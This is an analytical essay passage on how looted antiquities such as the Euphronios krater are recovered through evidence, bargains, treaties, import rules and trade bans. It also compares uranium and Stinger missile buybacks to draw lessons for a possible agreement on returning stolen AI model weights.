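The Euphronios krater is a large bowl for mixing wine and water, signed by the Athenian painter Euphronios in the late sixth century BC. The Metropolitan Museum of Art bought it in 1972 for at least $1 million. *Case Euphronios Krater and Other Archaeological Objects* (Contel, Soldan and Chechi, 2012) describes the dispute over its origin. The museum's director, Thomas Hoving, said the vase came from a private English collector, whom he refused to name. Many specialists doubted that a Euphronios could have gone unnoticed in a private collection for half a century, and in 1973 the New York Times argued that someone had smuggled it out of Italy. Hoving later admitted that he had strongly suspected the same.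 But Italy could not prove it, and so could not use its ownership law to recover the vase.

It took almost thirty years to prove that the krater had been looted. In 1995, Italian police found a chart of the looting trade that showed which middlemen supplied which dealers. It placed Medici near the top, which led to the raid on his storerooms in Geneva. Smarthistory's *From tomb to museum* recounts that his photographs included one of him posing beside the krater in the Met. In 2001, police raided the Paris apartment of Robert Hecht, the American dealer who had sold the krater to the museum, and found documents describing how diggers had taken it from a cemetery north of Rome in late 1971.

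Italy could now embarrass the museum, and it also threatened to refuse loans to museums that kept illegally exported objects or went on buying them. Losing those loans would have hurt any museum that shows Roman or Renaissance art. Italian prosecutors had also put Hecht on trial in Rome together with Marion True, a former curator at the J. Paul Getty Museum in Los Angeles. Curators elsewhere must have noticed her trial.

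The Met and Italy signed an agreement on 21 February 2006. Mazur's *The Italy-Met Euphronios Accord?* reproduces the full text. Italy became the owner of the krater, four other vases and a group of Hellenistic silver, 21 pieces in all. In return, the Met could keep the krater on display until January 2008 and the silver until 2010, labelled as loans from Italy. Italy also promised to replace them with four-year loans "of equal beauty" for the forty years of the agreement, and it named twelve vases from which the museum could choose.

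Under the agreement, Italy also gave up the right to bring any civil or criminal case against the Met or its executives over the 21 pieces, and nobody could use the agreement as an admission of liability. The Metropolitan Museum of Art (2006) said in its press statement that the agreement stipulated that the museum had acquired the pieces in good faith, but the English text that Mazur published records only that the museum rejected any accusation that it knew where the pieces came from.

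It is hard to say how much the evidence mattered compared with the threat. Italy probably had some legal right to the krater, though the Smarthistory account holds that it had none and that bad publicity moved the museum. Italy's 1939 law gave it a claim as owner once it could show where the diggers had found the vase. But Italy never had to test this in an American court, where the museum could have argued that the claim came too late. Contel and colleagues credit both the evidence and the threat, which seems right. The evidence made it hard for the museum to refuse, and the museum could point to the loans as a benefit of agreeing.

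Italy delivered the first loans on time. The krater returned to Italy in January 2008, and three Greek vases from Italian museums replaced it. Five years later, ArtsJournal journalist Lee Rosenbaum (2013) asked the Met's curator of Greek and Roman art how the rest of the agreement was going, and he refused to comment. But the relationship has lasted. In July 2026, the Metropolitan Museum of Art (2026) returned another group of objects to Italy and announced that eight Italian museums would lend 31 works for an exhibition opening in December.

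Some bargains transfer ownership but leave the objects where they are. In 2022, the Met helped arrange for more than 150 ancient Cycladic pieces from Leonard Stern's collection to become Greek property, and Greece let the museum keep displaying them under a 25-year loan. This can make sense for a state that wants its ownership recognized, but it would be useless for a dangerous AI model, because the holder would still be running it.

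### What the totals mean

Nobody knows what share of looted antiquities has been returned, because nobody knows how many have been dug up and sold. Looters work in secret, and no one can report the theft of a vase they didn't know was buried, the way a museum can report a stolen painting. The Manhattan unit's 6,400 objects could be a large or a very small part of what passed through New York.

*The Great Giveback* (Felch and Davidson, 2026) contains the largest count of returns, covering nearly 1,400 cases and more than a million objects, though the public record is incomplete, according to one of its forewords. Holders returned about 1.06 million objects, worth at least $2 billion, between 1950 and 2025 (Дага, 2026, a Ukrainian news summary of figures from the book reported by the Financial Times). But more than half of these objects came from one case in 2012, when an American company gave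 Spain 595,000 coins from a Spanish shipwreck.

The Manhattan unit's recoveries are worth roughly a quarter of that $2 billion, although they make up less than 2 per cent of the remaining objects. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover slightly different years and kinds of object, but it suggests that the unit pursues expensive pieces, which are likely to have good records and well-known buyers.

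A list of returns also leaves out claims that failed or that nobody made, so it cannot give a success rate. It does show that the number of cases has grown since the mid-1990s and has risen sharply since 2020, to almost 150 in 2024. Felch and Davidson conclude that specialised law enforcement makes a difference.

The Met's holdings give some idea of how much may remain unrecovered. The Antiquities Coalition, a group that campaigns against looting, cites a 2023 investigation in which journalists found more than 1,100 objects in the museum that had once belonged to people charged with or convicted of antiquities crimes. That is nearly three times the number of objects the unit has taken from the museum, though not all of the 1,100 are necessarily looted, and prosecutors may have taken some of them since.

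Individual cases are a better guide than the totals to how long a claim takes. The table includes the Maori panels, for which New Zealand had neither a prosecutor nor a valid claim of ownership.

| Object | Holder bought it | Evidence or sighting | Holder gave it up | Time between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euphronios krater | 1972 | 2001, documents in Paris | 2006, returned in 2008 | 5 years to the agreement, 7 to the return |
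| Python bowl | 1989 | 2014, matched photographs | 2017 | 3 years |
| Cleveland bronze | 1986 | 2023, warrant | 2025 | 18 months |
| Maori panels | 1973 | 1978, auction catalogue | 2014, for NZ$4.5 million | 36 years |

These famous cases may not be typical, but in the first three, most of the delay came before anyone had good evidence. The same is true of some bronze helmets and belly guards that the Manhattan unit returned to Greece in September 2026, about sixty years after looters dug them up in Crete.

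For a stolen AI model, even 18 months would be too slow, because newer models would probably have overtaken it by then.

### Whether returns hurt the trade

Returning antiquities may not reduce looting. By the time a museum gives up a vase, the people who dug it up and sold it have usually had their money for decades. Eighteen convictions are few compared with 6,400 objects. The trial of Hecht, who sold the krater, ended in 2012 because the time limit on the charges had run out. The Met gave up the krater but admitted no wrongdoing and received other vases to display. Tess Davis, who directs the Antiquities Coalition, complains that the museum still "appears to be waiting" for a prosecutor or a foreign government to bring proof.

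The best reply is that seizures frighten buyers, whom looters need. A museum that has lost a $26 million object will check the next one more carefully. The Met set up a provenance research team in 2023, which now has 12 members. Some curators now come forward without waiting for a warrant. Archaeology's *New York’s Antiquities Trafficking Unit Recovers and Returns Looted Artifacts to Turkey* describes how Michael Taylor, a curator at the Virginia Museum of Fine Arts, contacted the unit himself about plaques from an ancient temple in Turkey. The unit returned 41 of them.

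This reply is fairly convincing for large museums but less so for private collectors, who don't have to show anyone what they own. The objects that the Met gave up in June 2026 had entered its collection between 1971 and 2001. Those dates fit either view, since the museum may have bought more carefully after 2001, or evidence about later purchases may not have surfaced yet. Nobody can show that looting has declined, because the objects looters dig up can't be counted.

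### What made return possible

Contel and colleagues doubted that other countries could easily repeat Italy's success with the krater, citing the vase's value, the evidence about the people who had traded it, Italy's determination and its existing agreement with the United States. Several countries have since made similar bargains with museums. The successful cases share a few conditions, which model weights meet only in part.

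Python's bowl is unique and stood in a public gallery with its picture online, so one researcher with a photograph could find and recognise it. A copied weights file is also recognisable, but only to someone who can examine it, and a holder has no reason to display it.

Medici's Polaroids, Hecht's papers, the Met's own notes about dirt and the soil inside the Cleveland bronze were also evidence of how the objects had travelled. A weights file carries no physical traces of its journey, and a stolen copy is identical to a licensed one, so the proof would have to come from access logs, export registers or messages between the people involved.

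Holders who returned antiquities usually had a reputation to protect. Museums depend on donors, visitors and loans from other museums, so they suffer when newspapers call them receivers of stolen goods. By contrast, George Ortiz, a private collector, kept the Maori panels until his death. A large cloud company or a well-known AI developer would also have a reputation to protect, but a criminal group or a foreign army would not.

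In the krater case, Italy could also offer the holder other vases and an end to the threat of prosecution, which the holder wanted more than a fight. A state that wanted weights back could offer chips or access to a better model, but it would struggle to check that the holder had not kept a copy.

In the seizure cases, a prosecutor also had power over the place where the object was. The Met has lost 402 objects partly because it is in Manhattan, and even the Cleveland bronze was in the United States and had a trail that ran through New York. A prosecutor has the same advantage with a weights file while its only copies are on servers in the prosecuting country, or in one willing to help. But the holder could send a copy elsewhere overnight, whereas the Cleveland museum could hardly have moved a larger-than-life bronze out of the country unnoticed.

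## Agreements between states to return things

If a collector flies her own carving from Wellington to London without an export permit, she has not stolen it, so an English judge has no reason to take it from her. Britain and New Zealand could agree that each would send back objects exported without the other's permission, and Parliament could make that agreement part of English law. The judge would then be applying an English statute instead of enforcing a foreign government's penalty, and would only have to decide whether the carving met the statute's conditions.

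Governments have written four main kinds of agreement for returning antiquities. They differ mostly in how much the claimant has to prove, and to whom.

### Two treaties for the whole world

The oldest of these agreements is the *1970 UNESCO Convention* on the illicit trade in cultural property, which more than 140 states have joined. Under Article 7, a member must recover and return an object only if it was stolen from a museum, monument or similar institution that had it in its inventory. The state of origin has to ask through diplomats, supply the evidence, pay the costs of return and compensate an innocent buyer. The duty covers only objects that entered the other country after both states had joined.

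The Wellington carving would stay in London under these rules because it was never in a museum. A vase newly looted from a tomb would not have to be returned either, because it could not have been listed before it was found. For illegally exported objects in general, members promise only to stop their museums from acquiring them, so far as national law allows. Article 9 lets a state whose archaeological sites are being pillaged ask the others for help, including import controls, but it mainly commits them to negotiate. *Fifty-Five Years After the 1970 UNESCO Convention* (Iosifidou and Stamatoudi, 2025) lists vague wording, unrecorded finds and the lack of any enforcement mechanism among the Convention's main weaknesses.

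UNESCO knew about some of these gaps and asked UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body in Rome that harmonises private law, to fill them. This led to the 1995 Convention on Stolen or Illegally Exported Cultural Objects, which requires anyone who holds a stolen object to return it. An illegally excavated object counts as stolen if the law of the country where it was dug up classes it as stolen.

Article 5 covers cases like that of the carving. It allows a state to ask a court in another member state to return an illegally exported object, without claiming to own it. The state must show either that the object is of significant cultural importance to it, or that the removal did serious harm of a kind the treaty lists, such as the loss of scientific information or of an object's use by an indigenous community. It must sue within three years of learning where the object is and who has it, and within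 fifty years of the export. A buyer who neither knew nor should have known about the illegal export receives fair compensation. The article generally doesn't apply to objects exported during their maker's lifetime or within fifty years of the maker's death, so it excludes nearly all modern objects.

New Zealand lacked this claim in its case against Ortiz, and it joined the convention in 2006. But the treaty binds only its members, and most countries with big art markets have not joined. UNIDROIT's *International Protection of Cultural Property* (2026) lists 56 member states as of March 2026, including China, Italy, Greece, Iran and Nigeria. France, Switzerland and the Netherlands signed in the 1990s but never ratified, and the United States, Britain and Germany did not sign.

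Prott (2009), in *The UNIDROIT Convention on Stolen or Illegally Exported Cultural Objects*, blames the art trade for states not joining. The trade campaigned fiercely against ratification and took out an advertisement in Le Monde when France was considering it. Prott represented UNESCO at the negotiations and is hardly neutral, but the list of members mostly supports her. The exceptions include Egypt and Türkiye, which have lost a great many antiquities and have not joined either.

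### The European version

The strongest of the four designs is the European Union's *Directive 2014/60/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which replaced a narrower directive of 1993. It covers any object that a member state classifies as a national treasure, even if the state does so after the object has left the country. A vesting law, by contrast, must be in force before the object leaves. Under the directive, a government that first learns of a looted statue when it appears in a foreign saleroom can classify it that day.

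The government then sues in the country where the statue is. It files a description of the statue and a declaration by its own authorities that someone removed it unlawfully. If the court finds that the statue is a national treasure and was removed unlawfully, it must order the statue's return, whoever owns it. Ownership is settled afterwards, under the law of the country that gets the statue back. The possessor receives compensation only if he proves that he took due care, for example by checking the export papers and consulting registers of stolen art. In the meantime, the host country must preserve the statue and stop anyone from moving it to escape the proceedings.

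The claimant state must bring its claim within three years of its authorities learning where the object is and who has it, and within 30 years of the object's removal. The 30-year limit is usually extended to 75 years for objects from public collections and some religious ones. The directive does not cover objects removed before 1993.

States have rarely used these powers in court. Prott reported that nobody brought a case in the first three years of the 1993 directive. Governments recorded six requests for return through the courts between 2008 and 2011, according to the European Commission's *Fourth report on the application of Council Directive 93/7/EEC* (2013). The Commission's *First report on the application of Directive 2014/60/EU* (2021) found only two court proceedings under the 2014 directive from 2015 to 2020.

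Prott's explanation is that dealers and buyers who see good evidence now give the object up without waiting for a lawsuit. The 2013 report gives this some support, listing 22 returns by agreement, including nine of wooden statues and other church art to the Czech Republic. But the same report records that Italian police identified 10,372 objects as unlawfully removed in those four years, mostly from illegal digs, while its list shows only three returns to Italy, all of books and manuscripts. Italy recovered other objects through criminal cases and international conventions, but its returns under the directive were still very few.

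The member states blamed lawyers' fees, the cost of storage and transport, and the difficulty of proving that a looted object left the country after 1993. A declaration from the claimant's own ministry cannot settle the date if nobody knows when looters dug the object up. In one case a state could not sue because the object had already left the EU. This would be the usual outcome for a digital file, which can leave in an afternoon.

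Results under the UNESCO and UNIDROIT Conventions are harder to count. Romania told the Commission that it had recovered 235 objects under the UNIDROIT Convention. Prott notes that Canada spent about CAN$300,000 on legal work to return some textiles to Bolivia, although the UNESCO Convention puts most of the expense on the country requesting the return.

### An American agreement from request to return

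The United States carries out the UNESCO Convention mainly at its border. Under the Cultural Property Implementation Act of 1983, it can make an agreement with another member state, as it has with Türkiye, and then refuse entry to whole categories of that state's antiquities.

Türkiye first had to submit a request, which the State Department then took to the Cultural Property Advisory Committee. According to the U.S. State Department's *Cultural Property Advisory Committee*, the committee's eleven seats go to two representatives of museums, three experts in archaeology or related fields, three in the international art trade and three members of the public. Cultural Property News' *2021 Cultural Agreements Deny Access to Art*, which is critical of the agreements, stresses three of the law's tests: the objects must be subject to current looting, there must be no feasible remedy that is less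 burdensome, and other market countries are generally expected to impose similar restrictions.

The two governments signed the agreement in January 2021, and it took effect on 24 March. In June, customs published the designated list, which describes the types of object that the restrictions cover. The list is very broad, covering archaeological material from about 1,200,000 BC to AD 1770 and ethnological material up to 1923, so the critics have a point when they question whether all of it is being looted.

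Suppose a dealer now ships a Bronze Age pot of a listed type to New York. Customs will hold it unless he produces a Turkish export certificate or satisfactory evidence that it left Türkiye early enough, for instance before the restrictions began. Türkiye does not have to show who dug it up, or when. If the dealer can't produce either, the US government can seize the pot and have it forfeited, without compensation. It must then offer the pot to Türkiye, which pays for its return. The importer therefore bears the burden of proof that defeats most claimants in court, and even an honest importer with poor records loses.

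These agreements expire after five years unless both sides renew them. In August 2025 the State Department proposed renewing the agreement with Türkiye, and it approved the renewal in January 2026 after hearing from the committee. Only paperwork remained, but the exchange of diplomatic notes took until 5 May, and the restrictions expired on 24 March. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Extension of Import Restrictions Imposed on Categories of Archaeological and Ethnological Material* (2026), enforcement stopped that day and resumed seven weeks later, when the new rule appeared on 13 May.

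An archived version of the U.S. State Department's *Current Agreements and Import Restrictions*, with no entries later than 2024, lists 28 agreements in force, plus restrictions the United States imposed on its own for Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. In June 2026 the department announced that the committee would consider a new agreement with Romania and renewals for Albania and Nigeria. *Not MAGA* (2026), a post on the pro-collector blog Cultural Property Observer, called these "giveaways" and complained that every member of the committee was a Biden appointee.

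| | UNESCO Convention | UNIDROIT Convention, Article 5 | EU directive | US agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers return | Theft from an institution's inventory | Illegal export of an important object | Unlawful removal of a national treasure | Arrival at the US border of a listed object without papers |
| Who proves what | The claimant state proves the theft and the inventory entry | The claimant state proves the export and the importance or harm | The claimant state certifies the removal, and must be able to date it to 1993 or later | The importer proves that the object left lawfully or early enough |
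| Time limit | None stated, but only for imports after both states joined | 3 years from discovery, 50 from export | 3 years from discovery, 30 from removal (75 for some collections) | Restrictions last five years at a time |
| Compensation | For innocent buyers and holders with valid title | For buyers who neither knew nor should have known | For possessors who prove due care | None |

The claimant has less to prove with each design from left to right. The American design requires the least of the state of origin, but it works only on objects that pass through customs, which model weights do not.

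### Uranium that could be weighed

Governments have made agreements to take back dangerous things as well as cultural objects. The largest effort to take back dangerous things concerned highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a research reactor or a nuclear bomb.

From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied reactors and fuel to dozens of friendly countries. The exports were licensed, but the suppliers came to regret some of them. In 1996 the US Energy Department began a programme to take back spent American fuel from foreign research reactors. Rich countries paid for their own returns, and the United States paid for those of poorer countries. The United States also paid most of the cost of sending Soviet-supplied fuel back to Russia. That joint programme began in 2002 and removed more than two tonnes of highly enriched uranium from more than a dozen countries.

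Countries giving up highly enriched uranium usually wanted something in exchange. In August 2002, the Vinča institute near Belgrade let Russia take 48 kilograms of fresh fuel, but the Yugoslav authorities also wanted help with the leaking spent fuel in its storage pool. The US government had no authority to pay for that, so a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, pledged $5 million. Ukraine gave up its last highly enriched uranium in 2012, about 234 kilograms in all, and received low-enriched fuel and a new research facility in Kharkiv. Libya had promised to send back its last 5.2 kilograms in November 2009, but refused to let the Russian plane take the fuel. The fuel sat in its casks at a lightly guarded site for a month while Gaddafi's government complained that it had received too little for abandoning its weapons programmes.

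The programmes were far from complete. In 2004, the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the United States had sent about 17.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium abroad. The return programme covered 5.2 tonnes of it and seemed likely to recover only about half of that. Nobody was trying to recover the other 12.3 tonnes, some of which was in allied countries that did not want to return it.

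That was a poor result, but auditors could state it in kilograms. No one can do this for antiquities, and it would be much harder still for copies of a model. A reactor operator receives a known number of fuel elements, each with a serial number and a recorded mass. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count the elements, measure their radiation and seal the stores. Physicists can calculate how much uranium the reactor has consumed. If the operator should have ten kilograms left and the inspectors find nine, they know that one is missing. They also know that any uranium delivered to Russia is no longer in Libya.

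Some American nuclear agreements also include a return clause from the start. Since 1978, US law has required most new agreements to give the United States the right to demand its material back if the recipient tests a nuclear device or breaks its inspection agreement. A licence for model weights could contain a similar clause, but there would be no physical quantity to measure to confirm that the recipient had returned everything.

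### Missiles that nobody had counted

The Stinger is an anti-aircraft missile that one person can fire from the shoulder. From 1986, the CIA supplied between 2,000 and 2,500 of them, through Pakistan's intelligence service, to Afghans fighting the Soviet army. When the Soviets left in 1989, many of the missiles remained with local commanders, and the CIA began to worry that someone would use one against an airliner.

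Congress gave the CIA about $65 million to buy back the Stinger missiles that the United States had supplied to Afghan fighters. CIA middlemen offered roughly $80,000 to $150,000 for a missile that had cost the US government less than half as much. According to the journalist Steve Coll's history *Ghost Wars*, about 600 of some 2,300 were still missing in 1996. Some had already reached Iran. The CIA has never published how many it bought, and outside estimates range from a few dozen to a few hundred.

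The Taliban were thought to have 53 of the missiles. Coll recounts that a CIA officer flew to Kandahar in early 1997 to offer to buy them. At the going rate, the offer would have been worth several million dollars. The Taliban declined because they expected to need the missiles against Iran.

The uranium programmes dealt with governments that had signed for known quantities and wanted good relations with the buyer. When the CIA bought back Stinger missiles in Afghanistan, the commanders holding them had signed for nothing, and each purchase showed other commanders what their missiles were worth. Each purchase still left one fewer Stinger in the country. A government that paid for stolen weights would have no assurance that fewer copies remained, because the seller could keep one, and the payment would show other thieves that there was a buyer.

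### What an agreement on weights would have to contain

No treaty requires states to return or destroy each other's model weights. The UNESCO Convention leaves its members free to make special agreements among themselves, and a similar agreement on weights between two or a few states is easier to imagine than a treaty open to everyone. Its drafters could copy much of it from the agreements above.

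An agreement would need to define the models it covers. It could naturally start with the computing threshold that China's draft controls share with the withdrawn American rule. It should exclude weights that the developer has published and stop covering a closed model once an open one matches it, as the American rule would have done. A host country can check whether weights are already public, but it would have to rely on the other state's records of how much computing went into them, because it can't easily check this for a file it has never seen.

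An agreement could borrow its trigger for return from the EU directive. The requesting state would certify that the weights had left through theft or without a licence, and the host state's courts would not ask who owned them. To prevent false claims, the developer could register a cryptographic hash of the weights file when training ends. A hash is a short code computed from the file that identifies it without revealing its contents. If the hash of the file on the foreign server matches, it is the same file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so to identify an altered copy or another derivative model, the host would need a model fingerprint, which tests whether one model descends from another. Experts could dispute the result of that test.

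The host state would have to freeze the server before deciding whether to return the weights. The directive gives the claimant six months to check that an object is what it appears to be, which is reasonable for a painting in secure storage. For weights, a judge would need to act within hours, without warning the holder. Officials from both states could then confirm that the machine was offline, but not that nobody had copied the file before the freeze.

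The holder's main duty would be to destroy every copy, including backups and derivative models, and to name everyone who had received one. An inspector could watch the holder delete the copies it admits to having. But the whole agreement depends on the holder admitting to every copy, and nobody could verify that it had.

The host government would also have to promise not to keep or use the weights. This promise is impossible to verify too, and the government would be tempted to break it because its police would have the model once they seized the server. The agreement could require officials from both states to seal the drives together. That would help prevent an investigator from casually copying the weights, but it would not help if an intelligence service had already copied them.

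An honest buyer should get back what it paid if it can prove that it checked where the model came from. Paying in instalments would be better than paying at once, because the holder would have something to lose if a hidden copy came to light. Italy's deal with the Met spread its loans over forty years, and a state could similarly offer chips or access to a newer model for as long as no other copy appeared. This wouldn't verify deletion, and a holder who never shows the model to anyone may never be caught.

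Finally, members would have to refuse to host a listed model that arrived from elsewhere. Large cloud companies could check their customers' unencrypted files against the registered hashes. No one could use the agreement to verify whether a copy was running in a non-member state.

So the agreement could reliably deal with a known copy on a known machine. This would be useful in the first days after a theft, when there may be only one or two copies and the thief may have rented a server in a country whose government knows nothing about it.

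### Why the state that has the weights would sign

A government that is benefiting from another country's model has a reason to refuse such an agreement, because it would give up something useful in exchange for protection that it may not need. The membership of the UNIDROIT Convention shows that this reason can be strong even when the stakes are only commercial.

States probably have the strongest incentive to agree to return model weights when they have models of their own to lose. The United States and China each have developers whose weights the other might want, and China's new draft controls suggest that Beijing now thinks secrets could leave China. The two countries have also made narrow agreements before, including one on Chinese antiquities that they first reached in 2009 and extended in 2024, while Washington was restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. But antiquities flow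 mostly in one direction and don't affect the balance of power. Each government might well decide that it gains more by taking the other's weights than it loses by leaving its own exposed, particularly if it thinks its security is better.

A country with no leading AI developer has no leading models of its own to protect, so it would need compensation for returning another country's weights. Ukraine received a research facility in exchange for its uranium, and a poorer state might accept chips or cheap access to hosted models. The Libyan case shows that a holder can delay and ask for more. Delay would hurt a holder of weights less than it hurt Libya, because the holder can use the model during the talks.

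Fear of third parties may matter more than either. Russia helped to remove uranium from Serbia and Libya partly because, like the United States, it did not want terrorists to have a bomb. If a model could help a small group make a biological weapon, a government might want it off a criminal's server in its own territory, even if a rival had built it. That fear would not give the government a reason to delete its own army's copy. An agreement limited to privately held copies would therefore be the easiest to sign, but it would not cover copies held by a government's army, the holder that the other side fears most.

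## Trade bans based on where a thing came from

Collectors who buy ancient masks usually expect to be able to resell them. A government that can't recover a looted mask can make it harder to resell by banning trade in such objects unless the seller has papers showing that they left their country of origin lawfully, or before a certain date. The owner keeps the mask, but reputable auction houses and museums will refuse it. Buyers who expect this should offer less for undocumented objects, so looters should earn less by digging them up.

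The American import lists for countries such as Türkiye apply this idea only at the US border. The UN, the EU and museums have created broader versions.

### Bans on Iraqi and Syrian antiquities

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, though antiquities dealers largely ignored the ban. In May 2003, a few weeks after looters ransacked the National Museum in Baghdad, the Council lifted most of the sanctions but kept the ban on antiquities. Its *Resolution 1483* (2003) required member states to help return objects illegally removed from Iraqi museums, libraries and other sites, and to prohibit trade in anything illegally removed since August 1990. The ban extends to objects for which "reasonable suspicion exists" of illegal removal, according to the text reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

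Because suspicion was enough, a dealer with an undocumented Iraqi carving could not wait for someone to prove when it had left Iraq. Britain went further and made it a crime to deal in an illegally removed Iraqi object unless the dealer could prove that he neither knew nor had reason to suppose it had been illegally removed. In February 2015, the Council applied a similar ban to objects taken from Syria since March 2011, because Islamic State was making money from looting in Iraq and Syria.

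### EU licences and statements

EU Regulation 2019/880 covers objects from every country outside the Union, whether or not there has been a war there. It came into force in stages, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/880* (2019) dates the last stage to 28 June 2025, six years after the regulation was published. Kunstverwaltung des Bundes' *EU Import Regulation No 2019/880*, a German government guide, sets out three levels of control.

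| Object | Age | Value | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cultural object that left its country illegally | Any | Any | Banned |
| Archaeological finds and pieces of monuments | Over 250 years | Any | Import licence |
| Other categories, such as coins, paintings and books | Over 200 years | €18,000 or more | Importer statement |

An applicant for a licence must supply evidence that the object was exported legally from the country where it was made or found. An importer statement only requires the importer to sign a declaration to that effect and keep the evidence in case officials ask for it. A licence from one member state is valid in all. The European Parliament's *Import of cultural goods* describes an exception for art fairs, which lets a dealer bring in an archaeological object temporarily with a statement and requires a licence only if the object stays.

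The rules are weaker for objects with an unclear past, so vagueness can help an importer. If nobody can reliably determine the country of origin, or if the object left that country before 24 April 1972, the importer can instead show that it lawfully left the last country where it spent more than five years. A dealer importing an ancient engraved seal worth €2,000 needs no papers if they can avoid calling it an archaeological find, because its value is below the threshold for a statement. Importing the seal is still illegal if it left its country unlawfully, but customs officers would have to discover that themselves.

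### The museums' 1970 rule

American museums voluntarily adopted a simpler test. In 2008, the Association of Art Museum Directors recommended that museums not normally acquire an antiquity unless it was outside its country of origin by 1970, the year of the UNESCO Convention, or was legally exported after that. The Met and the Getty have similar guidelines, according to Smarthistory's *Provenance and the Antiquities Market*.

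The date has no bearing on who owns an object. A vase looted from Italy in 1965 would pass the test, although the Italian state already owned such finds. The test would also exclude a vase that had spent a century in a Dutch attic if nobody had kept the papers. The rule is attractive because a curator can apply it without studying the heritage laws of a dozen countries.

Museums can also make exceptions, which they publish in a register. In one entry, the Virginia Museum of Fine Arts lists an object whose earlier owners are named, without dates, in a 2001 Christie's catalogue. The museum acknowledges that this history still needs research, but it accepted the object under an exception for gifts that a museum was expecting, or objects it had on loan, before 2008.

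### A gold mask with no known past before the 1990s

In November 2025, Christie's listed a Thracian gold mask, 27 centimetres high and about 2,400 years old, for auction in London on 3 December, with an estimate of £100,000 to £150,000. The only history Christie's published, according to JournalCHC's *Missing in Action* (2026), was that a gallery with branches in New York and London had the mask in the late 1990s and that the current owner had held it since 2004. The mask had never appeared in an auction, an exhibition or a book.

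The Thracians lived mostly in what is now Bulgaria, and in parts of Greece and Türkiye. If the mask is genuine, somebody probably dug it up in one of those countries. Its papers don't show when, or whether it left legally, so a museum that follows the 1970 rule could not buy it.

The rules would be more complicated for a buyer in Paris. The EU's licence rules exclude objects found inside the Union, so a mask from Bulgaria would not need a licence, though Bulgaria might sue to recover it under the EU directive. A mask from Türkiye would need a licence and evidence that it had left Türkiye lawfully. If nobody could establish which country it came from, the importer might get a licence by showing that the mask had lawfully left Britain, where it has probably been since 2004. Officials could still refuse if they had reason to believe it was looted.

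Christie's withdrew the mask days before the sale and deleted its picture and description from the website. In May 2026, it told JournalCHC that it had done so "to conduct further provenance research". It did not say whether a government had complained. The owner apparently still has the mask, which will now be difficult to sell openly.

Poor ownership records did not deter bidders on other lots in the same auction. A Greek helmet sold for £69,850, about twice its high estimate, although its recorded history began in 1987 with the German collector Axel Guttmann. Archaeologists have long suspected that his helmets came from looted tombs. Another helmet, "said to be" from a French count's collection, sold for £27,940 against a high estimate of £18,000. A third, with a documented history of more than a century, beat its high estimate by only half. But Christie's may have set low estimates for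 the first two because of their poor records, so the comparison doesn't show that bidders ignored those records.

### What auction prices show

Sales records that cover longer periods are more informative. *Market Responses to Court Rulings* (Beltrametti and Marrone, 2016) used 20 years of auction records and found that after courts punished people in the trade, a larger share of the objects sold had a well-documented history, and buyers paid a larger premium for it. Smarthistory reports from the same data that sales of Egyptian pieces documented as outside the country by 1983, the year of Egypt's ownership law, more than doubled after the Schultz case. *The Effects of Judicial Decisions and Patrimony Laws* (Stoll, 2012) also linked legal events to higher prices for documented Italian antiquities.

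This is fairly good evidence that buyers care about provenance documents when courts punish people. But the premium for documented pieces can grow because their prices rise, even if the undocumented pieces that provide a looter's income still sell for as much as before.

Brodie and Manivet (2017), in *Cylinder Seal Sales at Sotheby's and Christie's (1985–2013)*, studied cylinder seals, which the UN ban on Iraq should have affected because most of them come from there. The seals are small engraved cylinders that people in ancient Mesopotamia rolled across wet clay. Brodie and Manivet recorded the lots in Christie's London and Sotheby's New York antiquities sales and sorted the seals by the earliest date that a buyer could, in theory, check. The table gives their results for Christie's from 2008, in 2005 pounds, and leaves out one seal with a first date after 1989.

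| Earliest checkable date | Lots offered | Lots sold | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 8 | 8 | £4,091 |
| 1970–1989 | 37 | 32 | £2,981 |
| None | 9 | 8 | £1,538 |

The higher prices in the top row seem to reflect a school's name rather than good papers. Four of the row's eight seals had belonged to Charterhouse, an old English school, and had a median price of £7,219. The median for the other four was £1,317, less than for seals with no checkable history at all. The samples are tiny, but an earlier pair of sales also suggests that good papers did not raise prices. Seals from the Erlenmeyer collection, assembled by the 1960s, had a median price of $1,406, about a third of the median for the much less well-documented Surena collection. Buyers did show some caution about Surena, since almost a third of its lots failed to sell.

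The number of seals on sale is also hard to interpret. Sotheby's almost stopped selling them in 2003, the year of the UN resolution, and Christie's sold very few until 2009. Neil Brodie at first credited the ban, but his *Through a glass, darkly* (2019) casts doubt on that conclusion. Sotheby's was moving upmarket. Between 2002 and 2007, it cut the number of lots it sold across all departments from 160,000 to 85,000, and most seals were too cheap to be worth selling. It did not resume selling even those seals with a history before 1970, which it could have sold legally.

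Cambodian sculpture allows a better test, because it can be compared with similar objects from other countries. The United States restricted imports of Cambodian antiquities in 1999, and the number offered at Sotheby's in New York fell sharply. But the number of Indian and Thai sculptures, which no such restriction covered, fell as well. The three groups together fell from 148 lots in 1998 to 10 in 2016. The import restrictions therefore probably explain little of the decline.

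Sotheby's may have become more careful after March 2011, when Cambodia objected to the sale of a temple statue valued at $2 million to $3 million. American prosecutors later sued for the statue, and it was returned to Cambodia in 2014. Late in 2011, Sotheby's turned away the stock of a deceased New York dealer because her daughter could not document it. This fits Beltrametti and Marrone's finding. The antiquities trade seems to respond more to the prospect of losing a case than to an unenforced rule.

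### How large the market is

The most widely repeated figures for the trade in looted antiquities have no sound basis. One common claim is that only the trades in drugs and weapons are bigger. The earliest version that Yates and Brodie (2023) found, in *The illicit trade in antiquities is not the world's third-largest illicit trade*, was in a 1974 letter from a US customs official, who ranked art second to narcotics and gave no evidence. Over the next fifty years, journalists, lawyers and officials changed "art" to "antiquities", added weapons to the list and often named Interpol as the source. Interpol said on its website that it had no figures to support the claim, although for a few years another page made a similar claim. Estimates of $4 billion to $11 billion a year are no better founded.

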